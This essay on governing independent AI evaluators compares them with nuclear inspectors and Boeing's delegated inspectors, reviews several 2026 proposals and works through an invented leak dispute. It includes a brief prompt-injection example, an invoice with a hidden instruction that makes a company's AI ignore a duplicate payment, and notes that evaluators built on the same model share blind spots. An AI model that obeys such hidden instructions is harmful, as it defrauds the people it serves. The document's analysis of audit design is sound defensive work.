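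Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations requires a nuclear plant's operator to give inspectors a rent-free office and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Embedded AI evaluators sought employee-level access in 2026 and largely did not get it. Plant staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

The NRC hires, pays, rates and promotes the inspectors. The plant's operator reimburses the agency for their hours through fees, but it cannot choose a cheaper or friendlier inspector, and the fee does not depend on the findings. An inspected firm can therefore pay for its inspection without gaining operational control of it. Listed companies pay for the PCAOB in a similar way.

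An inspector who spends years among the same people may still become too sympathetic to them. The NRC therefore normally limits a posting at one site to seven years, and regional managers visit to check that inspectors remain objective. A shorter limit would reduce inspectors' familiarity with the staff, but it would also waste their knowledge of the plant and make those with families move more often.

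Ethics rules bar NRC inspectors, their spouses and minor children from owning shares in companies on a list of nuclear businesses. Federal criminal law also forbids inspectors to work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating for a job. After leaving the NRC, they can work for the plant's operator, with limits on representing it before the government, so the hope of a later job may still influence them.

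The NRC keeps complaints about inspectors separate from disputes about their findings. An operator that thinks a finding is wrong can contest it with the agency. If it thinks the inspector lied or took a gift, it can go to the NRC's inspector general, who investigates misconduct by the agency's staff. NRC managers deal with inspectors' poor performance. The operator can give its views in all these cases but doesn't make the decisions.

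| | Boeing unit member | NRC resident inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the work | Boeing, within the functions the FAA has delegated | The NRC |
| Who rates the inspector | Boeing | The NRC |
| Who can stop the work at once | The FAA; in practice also Boeing, by reassignment | The NRC |
| Who decides unfitness | The FAA | The NRC |
| Who reviews that decision | The FAA, on internal appeal; no court | Normally the federal civil service appeals board, if the NRC dismisses the inspector |

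### Pressure on the regulator

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, were public employees, but they did not prevent a serious failure there. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner layer of stainless steel to hold back the pressurised coolant. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout the years the cavity was growing.

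In late 2001, NRC staff suspected that reactors of this type might have cracks, and they prepared an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year. NRC managers instead let it run until February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that they had done so largely to limit the financial cost to the operator. The operator had no power over any inspector's salary, but it won the delay by persuading the inspectors' superiors.

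The NRC has since come under pressure from the White House too. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, and to revise its reactor oversight programme to reduce "unnecessary burdens". Supporters of the order argue that slow and costly regulation has held back a safe source of power. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without giving a cause. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the remaining commissioners would find it hard to argue that the law protects them from dismissal without cause. The commissioners can cut a plant's inspection hours, but none of this gives a plant manager power over a resident inspector.

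### What the employer explains

Who employs the inspectors is the most convincing explanation for the difference in their exposure to retaliation by the inspected firm. Boeing decides Ortega's salary, her next assignment and whether she is furloughed, and the expert panel found that pay and furlough decisions still left room for retaliation. A plant manager has none of these powers over a resident inspector. The size of the difference is unknown because there appears to be no survey of resident inspectors comparable to Boeing's 2016 survey.

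Inspectors can miss defects even when the manufacturer does not employ them. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. FAA staff, whose pay Boeing did not review, had been issuing the final certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft for more than four years, and they also failed to notice that the bolts were missing. Michigan Public (2025) reported that accident investigators blamed Boeing for failures in building the aircraft and supervising safety, but also found that the FAA's inspections and audits had been ineffective.

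It also does not explain why a regulator gives way to a company. FAA employees told the expert panel that, in some cases, FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. What happened over Davis-Besse was similar. If Ortega had worked for the FAA, refusing to approve the wing part would have been safer for her career, but her superiors could still have overruled her.

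The two industries' accident records cannot show how much it matters who employs the inspectors. Boeing builds hundreds of new aircraft a year, while most American reactors have run for decades, and the two kinds of inspector do different jobs. A fairer test would be for the FAA to take over pay decisions for half the members of Boeing's unit and compare how often each half reported pressure and refused to sign.

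## Dividing the powers over an AI evaluator

The FAA approves the members of Boeing's safety unit, but Boeing still decides their pay. Several papers published in 2026 propose dividing the powers over AI evaluators among different bodies to avoid this problem. They explain in detail who should appoint, pay and inspect evaluators, but give much less detail on what should happen if a company accuses an evaluator of misconduct during a test.

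### Who designates, assigns and pays

Kalkar and colleagues propose the fullest design. A designation body decides which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but it conducts no evaluations itself, so it never oversees its own competitors. An IVO designated to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically qualify to test models for hacking.

The fund administrator, which collects fees from AI companies, picks the evaluator for each job through a committee whose members serve fixed terms. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that lists their questions, their methods and the evidence they need. The company can object if an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a required qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement. The evaluator earns its fee by completing agreed stages of the work. It gets no bonus for finding more failures,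 because that would introduce a different bias, toward reporting them.

The designation body picks some past evaluations for quality review at random, and others because the stakes were high or someone made a credible complaint. It can accept the work, ask for corrections, find the work deficient, or make the evaluator redo an unsupported analysis at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated deficiencies temporarily stops receiving new assignments.

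Two other bodies handle disputes with companies. An arbitration authority makes binding decisions about access to information, and a "skilled IVO panel" chosen by the fund administrator re-examines contested findings.

Kalkar and colleagues' design has gaps in how it handles suspected misconduct by an evaluator. An evaluator that mishandles secrets can lose its designation, but they don't specify who would investigate the leak. The pause covers only new assignments, so a suspected leaker could continue with its current one. A paused evaluator has no hearing, deadline or right of appeal, although the fund's budget includes money for "appeals". A public authority would approve that budget, but nobody is assigned to review the designation body's decisions about particular evaluators.

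### Safeguards in the contract

Brundage and colleagues focus on the relationship between the evaluator and the company. They want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, ideally in a public register, and to work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a more compliant evaluator. People moving between companies and evaluators would have to observe a cooling-off period. Where a long period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the evaluation.

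They also propose a "safe harbour" for evaluators who test in good faith. It would protect them from lawsuits and from losing their accounts or access, provided they do not take or misuse sensitive information. Companies could offer this by contract without waiting for a law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly recommends agreeing in advance on terms that protect access and independence.

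A safe harbour is least useful to an evaluator accused of leaking, because the evaluator is accused of breaking the condition for protection. Someone has to decide whether it did, and whether it keeps its access in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues expect such questions to arise after the event but don't say who should decide them. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" could also fine evaluators, and its board would have safeguards against capture, but their recommendation includes no complaints procedure, interim suspension or appeal.

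*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a clearer appeal route, but only for findings. The people whose work the auditors examined see a draft and have a fixed period to request corrections. If they or their managers still disagree, a review board can meet both sides and assign a separate team to conduct a new audit, without anyone having to accuse the original auditors of wrongdoing.

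### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander treat independence as a matter of degree. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, and its overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor | The system or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same reporting line | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
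| Substrate: what technology the auditor shares with the audited system | The same model, tools and hosting | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | A different model family, vendor and tools | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data |
| Evidence: who could alter it unnoticed | The audited system | The company or AI provider that holds the logs | Only a provider that fabricates records before signing them | Nobody, unless the secure hardware is compromised |

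An audit's overall score is its lowest grade, because a single weakness is enough for someone to get an undeserved pass. If a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit scores 3 for principal, but it scores 0 overall if the auditor uses the audited model and relies on that model's account of its own actions.

An automated evaluator built on the audited model scores 0 for substrate because the two share blind spots. For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice that makes a company's AI ignore a duplicate payment. A second copy of that AI, reading the same invoice, would probably ignore the payment too.

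Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the effect with assumed figures. In their example, the audited system misses 100 faults, 90 of them for reasons that also make an evaluator from the same model family miss them. The evaluator catches nearly all of the other ten. If the internal team running it reports 60% of what it catches, about six of the 100 faults are reported. A model from a different vendor would catch about 51, and the team would report about 31 of those. Under different assumptions, the share of faults reported with the same-family evaluator ranges from 2% to 16%, so the finding that a different vendor's model leads to more reported faults is more reliable than the exact figures.

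The calculation counts missed faults but not false alarms, so an evaluator that flagged everything would look excellent. The scheme also has no procedure for complaints, suspension or review of an overseer, because it grades the audit and not the people responsible for it. But it helps establish how much the evidence proves in a dispute.

### A dispute over failed safeguards

AI companies have worried about leaks from embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described discussions about having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. One source said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider intellectual property. A company may therefore accuse an evaluator of leaking after an unwelcome finding, and the accusation may be true.

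The following dispute is invented and assumes that the bodies Kalkar and colleagues propose already exist. The time limits, hearing panel, records custodian and appeal tribunal do not come from any of the papers above.

Larkfield has six people testing a developer's new model. On day 0 it sends the developer a draft report, which finds that the model's safeguards failed in 38 of 200 attempts to obtain working code for a cyberattack. That evening the developer discovers that Novak, one of the testers, has copied four confidential files to an outside server. The developer accuses Novak of leaking secrets to a rival. It also claims that Larkfield scored the attempts wrongly and is too incompetent to keep its designation.

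The designation body's complaints officer divides the complaint into four questions.

| Part | Question | Who decides | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Could Novak's access cause another leak now? | The developer for 24 hours, then the arbitration authority | New use of a published body |
| Merits | Did the safeguards fail as Larkfield reported? | A skilled IVO panel | Published |
| Conduct | Did Novak or Larkfield break the confidentiality rules? | A hearing panel | New |
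| Fitness | Can Larkfield do this work competently? | The designation body reviews its work; the hearing panel decides any revocation | Review published, hearing new |

The answers can differ. The safeguards may have failed even if Novak sold the files. Scoring errors in one report are weak evidence of incompetence, because the science is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

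On the first day, the developer may block Novak's account immediately, because it controls the systems and is likely to notice a leak first. To do so, it needs a specific record, such as the log showing the copied files, and it must notify the arbitration authority within two hours. It cannot block the other five testers without evidence about them.

The block ends after 24 hours unless an arbitrator confirms it. The arbitrator hears from Novak and decides whether there are reasonable grounds to think his access would expose more secrets. If there are, the block can last until day 30, when the hearing panel is due to decide the conduct case. The panel can extend the block once, to day 60, if it finds in writing that a further leak is more likely than not. After that, Novak's access returns even if the case is unfinished. Like the limits on enforced leave for inspectors general, these rules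 require a reason specific to the person. They also prevent repeated renewals like those that kept Pauline Newman from hearing cases.

Both sides must also give copies of their records to an independent custodian within 24 hours. Larkfield hands over its prompts, results and scores, and the developer hands over its access logs and the four files. The custodian keeps a digital fingerprint of each record, so any later change could be detected. These signed records would score 2 for evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The developer could still fabricate a log before handing it over, so Novak can ask the company that runs the outside server for its own records.

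The five other testers continue the evaluation. If the arbitrator found that Larkfield as a whole posed a security risk, the fund administrator would assign another evaluator to continue from Larkfield's plan with the same access. On day 14 the report goes to the regulator with the developer's objections attached. Kalkar and colleagues likewise want unresolved disputes to stay visible in the record. The developer cannot use the complaint to keep the finding from the regulator, which decides what the finding means for the model's release.

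By day 30 the skilled IVO panel has repeated the test and counted 31 failures instead of 38. Larkfield had scored seven attempts wrongly, but the corrected failure rate of 15.5%, down from 19%, still means the safeguards don't work reliably.

The hearing panel consists of a retired judge, an information security specialist and an AI evaluator who does not compete with Larkfield. It finds that Novak broke the rules by copying the files to work at the weekend, but finds no evidence that they reached a rival. The panel bars him from confidential work for six months and orders Larkfield to block such transfers. It can impose these penalties if the breach was more likely than not. Revoking Larkfield's designation would require clear and convincing evidence, the standard that Rule 109 sets for more serious discipline of American military judges.

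The designation body then checks five of Larkfield's earlier reports. It finds no pattern of scoring errors, and by day 60 it accepts the work on condition that a second person checks future scores. If it had found similar errors in all five reports, it would have taken a fitness case to the hearing panel. Separating the investigation from the decision avoids the problem at the PCAOB, whose members both approve charges and hear the first appeal.

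Novak has 14 days to appeal. He argues that a six-month ban is too long for a careless mistake. A senior judge appoints the tribunal's three members for single fixed terms, much as a chief justice chooses the committee that examines Canada's military judges. By day 90, the tribunal shortens the ban to three months. It does not reconsider the safeguards finding, in keeping with the merits exclusion for American federal judges. Its decision is final, except that a court can correct legal errors.

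Larkfield could also have appealed against a penalty. The developer could not appeal for a harsher one, because that would let it prolong the case. It could, however, sue if the leak had cost it money.

### The same dispute with the developer in charge

Now suppose the developer holds every power. On day 0 it blocks all six testers, citing the copied files. It keeps the only copy of the access log and lets Larkfield's contract expire at the end of the month.

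Larkfield may be unable to publish its evidence. A contract seen by Reuters can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before, while evaluators it had an established relationship with could decide what to publish. So a new evaluator would be in the weakest position to object.

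The developer still stops the leak just as quickly, and it spends much less on lawyers and panels. But the regulator never receives the finding, and five testers lose their access although nobody has accused them of anything. No second team repeats the test, so Larkfield's seven scoring errors go uncorrected.

This outcome is harsher for Novak because he cannot explain himself to anyone outside the developer, but more lenient because he is not banned from working for other evaluators. He could join one the next week and copy another company's files. Other developers would therefore gain something from a shared disciplinary system, though each would lose some control over its own evaluators.

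If Larkfield had praised the safeguards, the developer might have settled for a warning to Novak. Larkfield can foresee this before it writes the report, so it again has a reason to be less candid, which independent assignment was supposed to prevent.

### Switching off an automated evaluator

If an AI model had scored Larkfield's 200 attempts and caused the seven errors, no one would need to hold a hearing before switching it off. But switching it off may also halt the evaluation, so the people who run the evaluation need some protection.

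None of the papers allocates this power, so this section proposes the following division. Larkfield's lead evaluator could switch the model off at any time. The developer could cut the model's connection for 24 hours if it threatened the developer's systems, under the same rules that apply to Novak. The designation body could stop evaluators from using the model for a particular kind of test if a quality review found it unreliable. In each case, human testers would take over the scoring, or the fund administrator would supply a different tool.

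Whoever switched the model off would record when and why they did so, and which tests were unfinished. Larkfield would keep the model version, its instructions and settings, and every input and score. Without these records, the IVO panel could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Larkfield had given it bad instructions.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a way to check the record of an AI evaluation in public grant-making. Under the proposal, an AI model scores applications before a human panel decides who gets funding. The model's provider sends a separate auditor an attestation report, which is technical evidence about the evaluation. The auditor verifies the report and handles applicants' appeals, while the agency keeps its model and scoring rules confidential.

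Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that attestation can prove which software ran but not that the software behaved correctly. They also require a named person to sign the final opinion, with the authority to withhold it. At Larkfield, that person would answer for the seven errors and could not blame the model.

### Cost, delay and the supply of experts

Dividing these powers is expensive. Suppose the repeat test takes 60 working days of experts' time, the hearing 24, the quality review 24 and the appeal 12. At $2,000 a day, the 120 days cost $240,000, or 12% of a $2 million contract. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for repeat tests from a protected reserve that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Company fees, like those that support the PCAOB, could cover the rest. A developer that knowingly makes a false complaint should pay the costs, since otherwise it could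 exhaust a small evaluator with accusations.

The case also takes 90 days. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, so the developer may have replaced the model before Novak's appeal ends. That matters more for the safeguards than for Novak, whose case concerns his own conduct. The regulator therefore needs the disputed report on day 14 and the repeat test by day 30. Even that could be too slow if the developer plans to release the model the next day.

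Staffing the case may be harder than funding it. It needs a second testing team and an evaluator for the hearing panel, none of them rivals or friends of Larkfield, and the field has only a few hundred people. But security firms and universities could supply some of the testers, and the hearing panel needs only one AI evaluator.

Even testers with no ties to Larkfield may share its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A second team with similar training could repeat Larkfield's mistake, so the fund administrator should choose a team that uses different methods.

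### Secrecy and capture

The hearing panel must examine the files the developer wants to protect. Kalkar and colleagues would give bodies that settle disputes only the parts of the record relevant to the case. Novak, or a lawyer bound to secrecy, should also see everything the panel relies on, because he cannot answer evidence he knows nothing about. If the developer refuses to show the files, the panel should disregard them, even if the charge then fails. The published decision would omit the secrets, so the public would have to take part of the reasoning on trust.

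A company or government might instead try to control the people who decide. Kalkar and colleagues place the fund administrator under the designation body for efficiency, but give the administrator separate governance. Anyone who captured the designation body could decide who is eligible for work and might also gain influence over who gets it. The hearing panel and the tribunal should therefore sit outside that body, and the senior judge should keep the list from which each panel is drawn by lot.

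Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, has a safeguard that could also protect the tribunal's members. Kalkar and colleagues report that no one can end a board member's contract without the consent of a separate group of trustees, who serve fixed terms. The trustees protect the board's budget less well, because the board still depends on Meta for money. A similar rule in an American federal agency might not survive *Trump v. Slaughter*.

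Outsiders would also need a way to notice capture. The arbitration authority could publish how often developers block evaluators, whether each block followed a favourable or unfavourable draft, and how often arbitrators confirm the blocks. If nearly every block followed an unfavourable draft and arbitrators confirmed almost all of them, journalists and legislators would have good reason to investigate the arbitrators.
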